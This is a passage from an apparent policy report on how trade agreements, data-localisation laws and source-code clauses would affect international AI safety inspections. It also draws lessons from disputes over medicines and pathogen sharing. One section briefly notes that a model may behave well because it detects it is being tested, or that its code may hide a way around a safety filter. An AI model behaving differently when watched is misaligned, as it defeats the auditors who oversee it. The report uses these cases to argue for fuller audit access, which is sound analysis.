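Indonesia said its agreement would continue, but in March it postponed ratification while it dealt with new American trade investigations, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia puts off ratifying ART as US opens trade probes* (2026). The agreement had still not entered into force when the law firm DFDL reviewed it in *US Indonesia Trade Deal*. In October, ministers were promoting its benefits, and Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still called it "proposed".

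Both agreements have affected trade, though neither is in force. In July 2026 the United States imposed new tariffs, citing forced labour. It charged Malaysia and Indonesia 10 percent and neighbours such as Thailand and Vietnam 12.5 percent, according to *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026). DFDL attributes Indonesia's lower rate to a promise in its agreement to ban imports made with forced labour. In November the United States proposed additional tariffs of up to 18 percent on Malaysian goods. It said it might raise them to up to 25 percent if it was dissatisfied with the consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). Johari, who had called the agreement void, now cited it as a promise that tariffs would not exceed 19 percent.

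The United States could use tariffs in the same way to obtain promises on AI inspections. This would be faster than negotiating at the UN, but a government that accepted inspectors only to avoid a tariff might back out once the threat was gone. Malaysia's minister disowned the trade agreement within five months, after the original tariff threat had lost its legal basis.

The data clauses were also unpopular in Indonesia, where civil society and industry groups warned that they would weaken national control over data (Khalisha, 2026, *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control*). Antara News reported that the digital minister, Meutya Hafid, told parliament that the agreement covered data flows in digital trade and did not transfer the civil registry to Washington. Negotiators of an AI agreement could face similar suspicion if they asked for access to "data" without specifying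 which records inspectors would see.

### More sites and restricted evidence

Requiring data to be processed locally increases the number of sites that inspectors would have to visit. Suppose a company serves ten countries from one data centre with 20,000 H100s. If each country required local processing, the company might build ten centres with 2,000 chips each, and inspectors would have to work under ten legal systems. Each centre could perform 10²⁵ FLOP of training in about five months, so inspectors enforcing that threshold would have to monitor all ten. A single centre would need more than forty years to reach a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, so inspectors enforcing that threshold could mostly ignore centres of this size unless several were used together for training.

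Data localization laws mostly affect where companies store customers' data and run finished models, and they do not force anyone to train models locally. A national computing project is more relevant to a limit on training, because it concentrates chips and may exist partly to train models.

Restrictions on evidence could be harder to avoid. Suppose an AI agent at an Indian payment company sends money to the wrong accounts, and its American developer wants the complete logs to find out why. The logs would contain payment data, which the developer could not keep in California. If the developer's servers had processed the payments, the company would have to make sure the payment data was deleted from them within a day, perhaps before anyone noticed the failure. A copy would remain in India, but the Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* requires the central bank's approval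 for sharing such data with an overseas regulator.

An early warning needs much less information. The company could report which model failed, what it did and how staff stopped it, without including customers' names or payments. An incident-reporting system could therefore work under India's rule, but a detailed investigation might have to take place in India. In Vietnam, even a short report might need approval if it contained core data, such as details of an electricity grid failure. Governments could reduce the delay by approving standard incident reports in advance.

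Test data raises a similar problem. An evaluator might want to see how a hospital's AI system responds to real patients' questions, but the hospital might be unable to send the questions abroad. The evaluator could run the test on the hospital's computers and take away only the results. This would protect the patients' data but make it harder for other countries to check the evaluator's work.

### National inspectors and a shared standard

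A government can send inspectors into a data centre on its own territory but not into one abroad, so localization gives it more control over services that it might otherwise be unable to supervise. In India, an auditor approved by the national cybersecurity agency must already check where payment companies store data. Vietnam's requirement for a local office gives its authorities someone to hold responsible when a foreign company ignores an order. But legal access to a data centre would not be enough if inspectors could not tell what its chips were doing, or if customers had encrypted their work.

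An AI safety agreement could let national bodies carry out inspections under a common standard. They would examine the logs inside the country and send the other parties only their findings, such as the number of chips and whether any training run exceeded the agreed limit. This would avoid most conflicts with localization laws. It would also be easier to accept for governments that object to foreign inspectors, as some have in nuclear negotiations.

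Regulators of medical devices already do something similar. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, authorities in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can rely on one audit of a manufacturer by an organization they have authorized. The Indonesia agreement requires Indonesia, which is not one of the five, to accept these audits. Indonesia must also accept US Food and Drug Administration inspections that found no problems at American drug factories. The same article does not require the United States to accept Indonesian inspections. An AI standard with such one-sided terms would give developing countries another reason to complain of gatekeeping.

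Relying on another country's regulator can also be dangerous. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating part of the work to Boeing, and other countries largely accepted its judgment. Crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia then killed 346 people within five months. China grounded the plane two days before the FAA did. If only American inspectors examined OpenAI and only Chinese inspectors examined Huawei's data centres, other countries would again have to rely on a foreign regulator's judgment, with less evidence to go on.

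A country that hosts a data centre may overlook violations, for example because the operator is an important investor. If its inspectors found 80 percent of violations but reported only half of those, other countries would learn of 40 percent. A joint international team could recheck a random fifth of the sites each year. If it also found 80 percent of the violations at the sites it checked, it would have a 16 percent chance of finding any given concealed violation. A host that concealed violations at ten sites would have a more than 80 percent chance of being caught at least once. Random checks could deter systematic cheating, though a single secret training run might still go undetected.

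The joint team would need permission to enter, so some of the original objection would remain. If a country refused, the parties could withhold chips or stop accepting that country's inspection reports. The FAA does something like this when it rates how well other governments supervise their airlines. It downgraded Malaysia in 2019, which kept Malaysian airlines from adding routes to the United States until 2022. For AI, an international body would be a fairer judge than a regulator from one of the AI powers.

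Many countries would also have to create an inspectorate from scratch. Indonesia had not set up its data protection authority more than three years after passing the law that required one, and AI inspectors would need rarer skills than data protection staff. Neighbouring countries could share a regional team, but then an Indonesian data centre might have to admit inspectors from Singapore or Vietnam.

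## Trade rules on source code and what safety inspectors would need

An inspector allowed into a data centre may also need to examine the software running there. Since 2018, several trade agreements have restricted governments' power to demand source code, the form of a program that people write and read, from foreign companies.

### What the clauses forbid

In a typical source code clause, each government promises not to require foreign companies to hand over their source code or show it to officials as a condition of importing, selling or using the software in its country. Companies can still share code voluntarily under a contract, and most agreements exempt government purchasing.

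Software companies sought these clauses to prevent forced technology transfer, in which a government makes foreign companies hand over valuable technology in return for market access. Officials might ask for code during licensing, for example, and a local competitor might end up with it. The complaint was mainly about China, but China opposed a source code clause in the WTO's e-commerce talks, and RCEP, to which it belongs, has none. *Algorithms Off-limits* (Irion, 2022) says that the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States, which nobody accuses of forced technology transfer, put the clause into agreements with one another to strengthen their position in later negotiations with other countries.

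Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, found little evidence that source code clauses protect companies, partly because the governments that force disclosure have not accepted them. Rangel and Wallach (2024), in *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees for Source Code*, add that TRIPS already requires WTO members to protect trade secrets, including undisclosed code. But TRIPS mainly restricts what others may do with a secret, while a source code clause stops the government from demanding it. This helps a company that distrusts the officials, but it also restricts regulators who would keep the code secret.

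Rangel and Wallach counted only 12 such clauses in early 2024, among 181 agreements with digital trade rules. Two of the most important since then are in India's agreements with Britain and the EU.

### From the Pacific to North America

The source code clause in the CPTPP, the Pacific trade agreement, covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. A chatbot on public sale would probably count as mass-market, while a model that a company keeps for its own researchers probably would not. The clause allows a government to require changes to the code to make it comply with the law. But it has no exception that lets regulators read the code, so they would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

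The US–Mexico–Canada agreement (USMCA) drops both of the CPTPP's limits on the software covered. It also protects algorithms expressed in source code, and defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". But it lets a regulator or court demand code for a specific investigation or proceeding, which the CPTPP clause does not. Jones and colleagues report criticism that this permits access only case by case. A rule requiring every high-risk system to pass a code inspection before sale might therefore breach the agreement.

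### The effect on the EU AI Act

A source code clause can affect legislation without a formal dispute. In 2020, the EU and Britain agreed not to require each other's companies to give access to their source code, with exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators who protect the safety of users online. A few months later, the European Commission's draft proposal for the AI Act gave independent auditors and public authorities "full" access to the source code of high-risk AI systems.

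In an internal note dated 9 April 2021, the Commission's trade department asked for narrower wording to match the agreement with Britain, according to a Euractiv report quoted in Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*. It wanted to delete the word "full", limit access to what was needed to check that a system complied with the Act, and bind anyone who saw the code to confidentiality. The Commission made all these changes before publishing its proposal later that month.

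After a campaign group asked for the trade department's papers on the Act in 2023, the Commission withheld two documents entirely and parts of two others, arguing that releasing them could help the EU's negotiating partners, including those in the WTO's e-commerce talks. It released more in September 2024, during an inquiry described in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access*.

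No tribunal had ruled on the EU's original wording, and authorities kept the right to see code when they needed it, so Jones and colleagues overstate the case a little when they write that the EU "had to" reduce its ambitions. Still, an AI safety agreement could easily be scaled back in a similar way. Trade officials would compare the draft with their existing commitments and ask for narrower inspection rights, and the public might not learn of it for years.

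### India's agreements with Britain and the EU

The trade agreement India signed with Britain in July 2025 includes a clause on source code. *India-UK CETA*, a commentary by a former Australian trade lawyer, points out that this clause goes beyond the WTO's E-Commerce Agreement, which has no such provision. India thus accepted a restriction from Britain that is not even in the plurilateral agreement it opposes.

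The clause, Article 12.15, has two footnotes that matter for AI. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, explains that one extends protection to algorithms embedded in the code but not to descriptions of them in other forms, such as technical documents. The other recognizes "algorithmic accountability", the principle that companies should answer for what their automated systems do, and lets authorities require a company to preserve its code and make it available for investigations, inspections, enforcement and court cases.

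India and the EU concluded their own negotiations in January 2026 and published the text in February. The European Commission's *EU-India Free Trade Agreement* (2026) carries a disclaimer that the text could still change before signature. Kushe considers the agreement's source code clause, Article 9.9, worse for India because it has neither footnote and seems to allow access only once an investigation or case has begun. Kushe argues that regulators need to find bias and safety failures before a system reaches millions of people.

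The clause allows more than this criticism suggests. The text (India's Department of Commerce, *Chapter 9 Digital Trade*, 2026) lets regulators demand code for an "investigation, inspection or examination" that enforces laws with a legitimate public purpose. It gives the same right to conformity assessment bodies, which check whether products meet legal requirements. They may make access a condition of sale, so they can ask for it before the product goes on the market. One footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the legitimate purposes, and another allows access to software for critical infrastructure. Jones and colleagues interpret similar wording in Britain's agreement with Ukraine as allowing checks before release. Both of India's agreements probably allow them too, and the one with the EU does so more explicitly.

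Kushe is right that the EU agreement does not require companies to preserve code or logs. If a developer updates its model every week, investigators may be unable to examine the version that caused an accident. But India could require companies to preserve these records under its own law. The missing footnote on documents matters less, because Article 9.9 does not mention algorithms, so no exemption is needed for descriptions of them.

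The exception covers demands that enforce India's "laws or regulations" but does not itself give an Indian regulator any powers, so India would first need a law or regulation that requires inspections before release.

### What counts as source code

None of the agreements Irion examined defines source code. Training code clearly qualifies, since it consists of ordinary programs that prepare data, run the training and record its progress. It is less clear whether other things an inspector might request also qualify.

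A model's weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, because nobody writes them line by line or can read them as a program. But Jones and colleagues warn that computer scientists have no settled definition of source code, and that a tribunal might extend the term to machine learning models and even training data. That argument would be easier to make under USMCA, because a trained model follows a sequence of steps to obtain a result.

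The EU would find it awkward to argue against India that model weights are a form of source code. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that draft rules for enforcing the AI Act would let the Commission inspect the source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure of general-purpose models. There would be little reason to list weights separately if they were a form of source code.

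Source-code clauses usually don't cover system documentation unless it reproduces the code, a limit made explicit in a footnote to the India–Britain trade agreement. The riskiest wording was in the American proposal at the WTO, which the United States abandoned in 2023. Rangel and Wallach argue that it defined "algorithm" broadly enough to cover written descriptions.

Test access lets evaluators give the model questions or tasks and record what it does. They usually do this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Irion worries, as do Jones and colleagues, that the clauses could cover APIs because APIs also consist of source code. This seems far-fetched for ordinary testing, since an evaluator who sends requests through an API never sees the API's code.

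### What safety tests need

Developers can reply that most safety tests require using the model but not reading the developer's code. Evaluators can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon by asking it for that help, and they can measure its hacking ability by giving it a practice network to attack.

Jones and colleagues cite Stephen Casper and others, who concluded in 2024 that testing a model only from outside is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and its answers may not show what it would do if someone removed its safeguards. Evaluators can check for both by studying the calculations inside the model or by retraining a copy. These methods require access to the weights, which the developer can provide on its own computers, but they seldom require the training code.

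Inspectors would need source code to answer some narrower questions, such as whether a company's software counts training computation correctly or contains a hidden way around a safety filter. Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, authorities can see a high-risk system's code only if they need it to check compliance and other tests and documents have proved insufficient. A safety agreement that set the same conditions would rarely conflict with a source code clause in a trade agreement.

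Rules on encryption could be a more serious problem inside data centres. Jones and colleagues note that some digital trade agreements stop governments from demanding proprietary information about encryption, except for national security reasons. They also note that developers might encrypt their systems to avoid scrutiny. An exception for source code alone would not help an inspector who could not decrypt the records.

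### An Indian request to a European developer

Suppose India joins an AI safety agreement and passes a law requiring an inspection before anyone sells a frontier model there. A company in Paris wants to sell its new model in India. The Indian regulator asks for test access, safety documents, permission to run experiments on the weights at the company's offices, and the training code.

Article 9.9 would apply because a European company owns the software and India has made access a condition of sale. It would not apply if an Indian ministry were buying the model, since the digital trade chapter excludes government procurement. It might not apply if the company only trained the model in an Indian data centre, although the company could argue that India was regulating the "use" of its training software.

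On these facts India would probably win. Only the training code is clearly source code, so the company would have little basis in the trade agreement for refusing the other requests. To get the code, the regulator could use the exception for inspections, because it would be enforcing an Indian law on AI safety, which the footnote names as a legitimate purpose. It would have to protect the code from unauthorized disclosure.

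An international inspection team would have a weaker claim to the exception, which covers India's own authorities and non-governmental bodies that exercise powers delegated by them. India might therefore have to delegate powers to the team, and it is unclear whether an international agency would qualify. Sharing the code with inspectors from other countries could also count as unauthorized disclosure unless the rules explicitly allowed it.

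If the inspection exception failed, India could turn to the general exceptions in *Chapter 19 General Provisions and Exceptions* (India's Department of Commerce, 2026). These allow measures "necessary" to protect public security, public order, life or health, or to enforce laws on matters such as safety. India must not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a disguise for restricting trade. To decide whether a measure is necessary, trade tribunals usually weigh its contribution to an important goal against its effect on trade, and ask whether a less restrictive alternative would work. The EU could argue that test access was such an alternative.

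A footnote also limits the public security and public order exceptions to cases of a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. India might be able to show such a threat after a model had helped testers design a dangerous virus, but it might have no evidence about that model before the inspection. The footnote does not cover the exceptions for health and for enforcing safety laws, so they would probably be more useful.

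The security exception gives a government more discretion, but it covers only military supplies, nuclear materials, and war or another emergency in international relations. A WTO panel ruled in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that tribunals can review whether such an emergency exists. A routine inspection of a commercial model would not qualify. India's trade agreement with Britain has a broader exception, according to *India-UK CETA*. It lets a government take any action it considers necessary for its essential security, including to protect critical infrastructure, unless the action is a disguised restriction on trade.

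The security exception in the India–EU trade agreement also covers actions taken to meet UN Charter obligations to maintain international peace and security. If the UN Security Council ordered AI inspections, which the United States or China could veto, India could carry them out without breaching the agreement.

If none of these exceptions applied, the outcome would depend on which treaty prevailed. The usual rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. India has not joined it, but tribunals treat most of the convention's rules as customary law. If all parties to an earlier treaty join a later one on the same subject, the earlier treaty applies only where the two are compatible. If only some of them join, the countries outside the later treaty keep their rights under the earlier one.

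So if India and the EU both joined the AI agreement after concluding their trade agreement, the AI agreement should prevail where the two conflict. But if the AI agreement required only "adequate testing before release", the EU could argue that there was no conflict, because India could comply with both treaties by testing the model without seeing its code. The EU could also argue that trade and AI safety were different subjects. If the EU stayed out of the AI agreement, India would have promised the EU to protect source code and promised other countries to carry out an inspection, and it might have to break one of these promises.

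The Paris company could not normally bring a case under the trade agreement. It would have to persuade the European Commission to bring one, and the Commission would then be challenging a power that it uses in Europe. The company could more easily refuse to sell the model in India. That would be costly because India is a large market, but threatening to withhold the model from Ghana or Nepal might make either country drop the request.

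### How much one exception could fix

One explicit clause could remove most of the legal conflict among parties to an AI safety agreement. The India–EU agreement's rule on taxes is a useful model, under which a tax convention prevails wherever the two agreements are inconsistent. An AI safety agreement could likewise state that its inspection rules prevail over its parties' trade agreements. The clause would need to name source code, weights, documentation and encryption, and cover international inspectors. Adding it would be much easier than amending every trade agreement separately.

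Jones and colleagues would prefer to remove source code clauses and rely on rules about trade secrets. They recommend that governments that keep the clauses define source code narrowly enough to exclude APIs, and exempt any assessment done on a regulator's behalf. Rangel and Wallach doubt that exceptions can keep up with the technology, because all parties to a trade agreement must consent to any change. A clause giving priority to the safety agreement, including any later amendments by its members, would largely solve this problem.

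But the clause could not remove the rights of countries outside the safety agreement. If the United States stayed out, Mexico would still have to protect American companies' code under USMCA. Malaysia and Indonesia would have similar duties if their agreements with the United States took effect. This is the most important legal gap, because most frontier developers outside China are American. USMCA would let Mexico require code for a specific inspection, but it might not let Mexico require every developer to submit its code before release.

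Even with an exception, inspection would also conflict with secrecy in practice. Companies fear that regulators will leak their code, and the theft of a frontier model's weights could do more damage than many of the violations inspectors might find. Inspecting the weights on the developer's computers would reduce this risk, but inspectors would then have to trust equipment that the developer controls.

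### Who benefits now

Article 9.9 binds India and the EU equally, but the EU can make more use of its exceptions because it has the AI Act, officials to enforce it and a market that few developers want to leave. Kushe argues that the EU also gains by limiting foreign scrutiny of European companies while keeping stricter scrutiny at home. Software developers benefit because they have to show their code to fewer governments, and India's software exporters get the same protection in Europe.

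Some richer countries have also had doubts about source code clauses, as the American withdrawal at the WTO showed. New Zealand stopped negotiating such clauses after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, found that the CPTPP clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about bias in algorithms. A developing country that asked for a safety exception might find allies among richer ones.

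The countries with the most to lose are those that import AI but have no AI law or testing staff of their own. A test in Brussels may not show them how a model answers medical questions in Hausa or Bengali. A source code exception would give these countries a legal right, but they could not use it until they had the law and staff to do so.

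## What the medicines and pandemic disputes show about benefit sharing

In 2001 WTO members confirmed that governments could override drug patents to protect public health, but many poorer countries could not use this right because they had no factories that could make the drugs. Developing countries had accepted the patent rules in an earlier bargain in return for trade benefits. Disappointment with that bargain still affects how these countries negotiate over vaccines and virus samples.

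### The bargain behind TRIPS

TRIPS, the WTO agreement on patents, copyright and trade secrets, took effect in 1995. It requires members to offer patents on almost every kind of invention, including medicines, for at least 20 years from the date of application. Dozens of countries had previously offered no patents on medicines. India had stopped granting them in 1970, and its companies had become some of the world's largest makers of cheap generic drugs.

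In the talks, which ran from 1986 to 1994, developing countries wanted better access to foreign markets for their clothing and crops. Richer countries promised to abolish their quotas on clothing imports within ten years and to reduce farm tariffs and subsidies. Most developing countries had until 2000 to apply TRIPS, and those that did not grant patents on medicines had until 2005.

Poorer countries also negotiated under pressure. The United States put 100 percent tariffs on some Brazilian goods in 1988 because Brazil would not grant patents on medicines. At the end of the talks, governments had to accept all the new agreements as a package. The United States and the European Community also left the old trade agreement that the WTO replaced, so a country that rejected TRIPS would have lost market access it already had. Richer countries met the participation condition partly by making countries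 that stayed out worse off.

Rich countries kept their promise to remove their clothing quotas, but as late as the rules allowed. They chose which quotas to remove first, began with goods they had hardly restricted, and kept most of the important quotas until the last day of 2004. China, which had joined the WTO in 2001, then took much of the new trade, and within months the United States and the EU were limiting Chinese clothing again. Farm protection fell much less than developing countries had hoped. The World Bank estimated in 2001 that TRIPS would eventually bring American patent owners about $19 billion a year, though part of this would come from other rich countries.

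Some developing countries did well. Bangladesh's clothing exports kept growing after the quotas ended, and as a least developed country it did not yet have to grant patents on medicines. But governments had to write the patent rules into their own laws, while how much they benefited depended on what richer countries and competitors did later. A country that accepted AI inspections now in return for access to future models would take a similar risk.

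### Compulsory licences

A compulsory licence lets someone make a patented product without the owner's permission, in return for a payment. TRIPS lets governments issue such licences, but the applicant must usually try to get a voluntary licence first, and production must be mainly for the domestic market. In an emergency, a government can waive the requirement to try for a voluntary licence.

The HIV epidemic turned these conditions into a major dispute. In 2000 a year's treatment cost more than $10,000 per patient in rich countries. Early in 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a version for $350. 39 drug companies were then suing South Africa over a law meant to make medicines cheaper, but dropped the case that April after worldwide protests. In October, after the anthrax attacks, the US government threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic, which made it awkward for the US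 to object when poorer countries wanted to do the same for HIV drugs.

In November 2001 ministers adopted the Doha Declaration on TRIPS and public health, which confirmed that each government may decide on what grounds to issue compulsory licences and what counts as an emergency. But countries without drug factories might still have nobody to buy from, because a company with a compulsory licence in India, for example, had to sell mainly in India. Ministers asked for a solution by the end of 2002, and members agreed on one in August 2003. Under this export waiver, the importing country tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much. The exporting country then licenses exactly that amount, and the manufacturer marks the pills to prevent their resale in richer markets.

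The waiver's one well-known use was to export HIV drugs from Canada to Rwanda. Canada passed the necessary law in 2004, and Rwanda notified the WTO in July 2007. The Canadian company Apotex delivered about 15 million pills in two shipments in 2008 and 2009, enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year. Apotex said it would not repeat the process unless governments simplified it. In 2021, Bolivia tried to use the waiver to buy COVID-19 vaccines from another Canadian company, but the company never got a licence.

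Compulsory licences for domestic use had more effect than licences for export. Brazil won large price cuts on HIV drugs by threatening to issue them, and issued one in 2007. When Thailand issued several, the American company Abbott stopped introducing new medicines there. The Doha Declaration was therefore most useful to countries that had their own drug industry or a market that companies did not want to lose.

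### The COVID-19 waiver

In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that WTO members suspend rules on patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets for products used against COVID-19 until most of the world's people were immune. More than 60 countries eventually sponsored the proposal. The EU, Britain and Switzerland argued that patents were not the main obstacle and that existing compulsory licences were enough. In May 2021 the Biden administration supported a waiver for vaccines only.

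Ministers adopted a much narrower decision in June 2022. For five years, eligible developing countries could authorize production of COVID-19 vaccines without the patent owners' consent and export any share of them to other eligible countries. The decision did not require companies to reveal how they made the vaccines, and it did not cover tests or treatments. Members had six months to decide whether to add those but had still not agreed in early 2024. By then, no government had notified the WTO that it was using the decision.

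A waiver might still have been useful in 2020, even though the later one went unused. By June 2022 there were more vaccine doses than health services could give, so manufacturers had little reason to start new factories. But even earlier, patents were probably not the only obstacle, because manufacturers also needed know-how, equipment and trained staff. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet the South African company Afrigen needed until early 2022 to make a laboratory version of Moderna's vaccine without Moderna's help, and it was still far from mass production.

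India, which sponsored the proposal, was also a vaccine supplier. When infections surged there in March 2021, it restricted vaccine exports, and COVAX, the scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, lost its main source. At the end of 2021, only about 9 percent of Africans were fully vaccinated. African governments afterwards wanted binding claims on vaccines as they were produced, because suppliers in both rich and poor countries had served their own people first.

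WTO members took twenty months to move from the first proposal to a decision. If governments put off deciding who may use defensive AI tools until a wave of AI-assisted attacks had begun, they would probably agree too late to help many victims.

### Flu samples for vaccines

Developing countries had more power over vaccines when companies needed something from them. By 2007 more people had died of H5N1 bird flu in Indonesia than in any other country. For decades, countries had sent flu samples to a World Health Organization (WHO) network, which uses them to track how viruses change and choose strains for vaccines. Indonesia stopped sending samples after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might be unable to afford.

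This endangered Indonesians too, because foreign laboratories could no longer check whether the virus was becoming easier to catch. But it worried richer countries, which could not get the same strains elsewhere. After four years of talks, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under the framework, countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that receive them sign contracts with WHO. A vaccine maker chooses at least two commitments from a list that includes donating at least 10 percent of its vaccines during a pandemic, reserving at least 10 percent at affordable prices, and licensing its technology to developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay WHO a combined total of about $28 million a year, which was half of the network's estimated running costs when members agreed on the formula.

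The contracts are weaker than the framework's headline terms. Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, report that many vaccine makers promised 10 percent of their pandemic vaccines, 8 percent as a donation and 2 percent at affordable prices. Makers of other products promised fixed amounts, such as 250,000 test kits or 25 million syringes. Some terms are secret. Some contracts also excuse a company from its duties during events beyond its control, and a few of these list pandemic influenza as such an event, so a promise of pandemic vaccines might not apply in a pandemic. Nobody knows how these clauses would work in practice, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011.

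Contracts also slowed the sharing of viruses, since laboratories could not send samples to a company that had not signed one. WHO responded with a notice that lets the shipment go ahead while the company negotiates. A company that does not accept the obligations must cancel its request. An AI incident system could likewise pass on urgent evidence at once and settle the terms of its commercial use afterwards.

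### An adopted treaty that nobody can sign

The WHO Pandemic Agreement would extend this exchange to other pathogens. The World Health Assembly, which represents all WHO members, adopted it on 20 May 2025 after three years of talks. A committee had approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025) in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*. The United States stayed away from the final talks and left the WHO in January 2026, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations*.

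Article 12 sets up the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system (The World and Japan Database, 2025). Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and, "on an equal footing", receive benefits from their use. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produced them. It would donate at least 10 percent of its production and offer the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices.

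If participating companies made a billion vaccine doses, WHO would receive 200 million, at least half of them free. Under the usual flu contract, it would get 80 million free and 20 million at affordable prices. But only companies that join the system owe anything, so if half of the world's production came from companies that stayed out, WHO's share of all doses would be 10 percent.

Governments left most of the other terms to an annex, and they can't sign the treaty until the Assembly has adopted that annex. The treaty then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that a draft from a year earlier, in April 2024, would have left two more years of talks to settle how the PABS system would work, and that 22 campaign groups urged countries not to accept postponement or weaker terms.

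The annex was supposed to be ready by May 2026. The first draft, published in October 2025, grew from seven pages to thirty-seven as delegations put back everything they thought was missing, according to Morich and colleagues. In December, groups representing more than 80 developing countries asked to negotiate standard contracts immediately. They insisted that this work "cannot be deferred to the Conference of the Parties", the body that will run the treaty (Shashikant and de Vito, 2025, *Developing countries call for standard PABS contracts under Pandemic Agreement*). Richer countries wanted more flexible commitments and worried that strict contracts would discourage research.

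Negotiators abandoned the deadline on 1 May 2026, saying they needed more time (WHO, 2026), and on 22 May the Assembly gave them until May 2027. Third World Network reported that Pakistan and other developing countries wanted the Assembly's decision to mention contracts with WHO, and that Japan, Switzerland and the EU resisted. The final decision did include "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". This is a gain for developing countries because it makes purely voluntary benefits harder to defend, though the contracts' contents are still in dispute.

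### The African and European models

At the July 2026 talks, the African Group proposed a "federated" model and the EU a "hybrid" one. In *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a paper for Germany's Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Buder (2026) finds considerable overlap between them. Both would use a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, databases that meet common standards, and binding contracts. Both would also give each sample a permanent identifier that stays with any sequence derived from it, so that others can trace where it came from and who has used it.

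The main difference is who controls the data. In the African model, samples and sequences would stay with the country that found them or with a regional centre. Before using the data, companies would register, accept that centre's conditions and sign a contract with WHO. They would also promise to donate 10 percent of their products and sell another 10 percent at cost. *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes the proposal's principle that the analysis happens where the data is and "only the results leave". Critics, including the EU, fear delays. The African Group replies that a European genetic data project works similarly across 22 countries and can answer queries in 5 to 30 minutes.

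The EU wants to build on existing practice, in which scientists share sequences through several databases. Under its plan, each country could choose how openly to share, and users' duties would depend on who they were and whether there was an emergency. Practice has varied in recent outbreaks. Swiss-based researchers published a hantavirus sequence in 2026 without restrictions, while Ugandan and Congolese researchers limited the use of an Ebola sequence they posted on the same platform, according to Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*. But if a company can download a sequence anonymously, it has little reason to sign a contract that commits a fifth of its output. Algeria, speaking for the African countries, warned against parallel channels that would preserve the system that failed during COVID-19 (Cullinan, 2026, *Pandemic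 Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*).

James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, an American group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, thinks both sides are seeking the wrong kind of leverage. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that companies can often get a pathogen from another source, and that proving which sequence a company used may be impractical. Love would instead have governments refuse to approve or buy a pandemic product unless its maker had an access agreement with WHO. This would keep scientific data open and be easier to enforce. However, companies most need the approval of rich countries' governments, so the plan depends on whether those governments are willing to use this power against their own drug industries.

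Separate American deals are weakening the developing countries' position. By May 2026, 24 countries in Africa and Latin America had agreed to give the United States samples and data in return for health funding, according to Moon (2026), in *The Pandemic Agreement's Unfinished Chapter*. The funding is an estimated $20 billion over five years, an average of about $170 million a year for each country. Much of it pays for health programmes that the United States might have supported anyway, so it isn't simply payment for the samples. But for a single health ministry, it is a more certain benefit than a share of vaccines in a future pandemic. Moon warns that companies might get the data from the United States and bypass the WHO system.

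### The talks in late 2026

The September round made modest progress. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that countries were close to agreeing on the steps to follow after someone finds a dangerous pathogen: assess the risk, notify WHO, make the material available through authorized bodies and attach identifiers. They did not agree on whether these steps would be a legal duty. Many countries, mostly richer ones, wanted notification within 24 hours. A delegate from a developing country said that as long as richer countries rejected contracts and early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations to share". Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that almost every regional group had called for contracts at the start of that round.

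Positions on benefits have also shifted. The EU now accepts, within limits, that some sharing of products should begin in an international health emergency, before it becomes a pandemic. Governments still disagree about what companies should pay. Some think companies should cover only the system's running costs, while others want payments that rise with the value of the products.

The next round ran from 2 to 13 November and opened with familiar positions. Algeria called access and benefits inseparable. Pakistan rejected the argument that companies can get sequences elsewhere, saying countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back", according to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026). The round ended without an annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that members repeated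 their commitment to finish by May 2027.

### What would play the part of the samples in AI

A virus sample provides safety information that a poorer country may have and richer countries want. Indonesia could bargain with its samples because foreign laboratories needed them soon and could not easily find substitutes. An AI safety agreement would also depend on information from poorer countries, but their governments would rarely be the only source.

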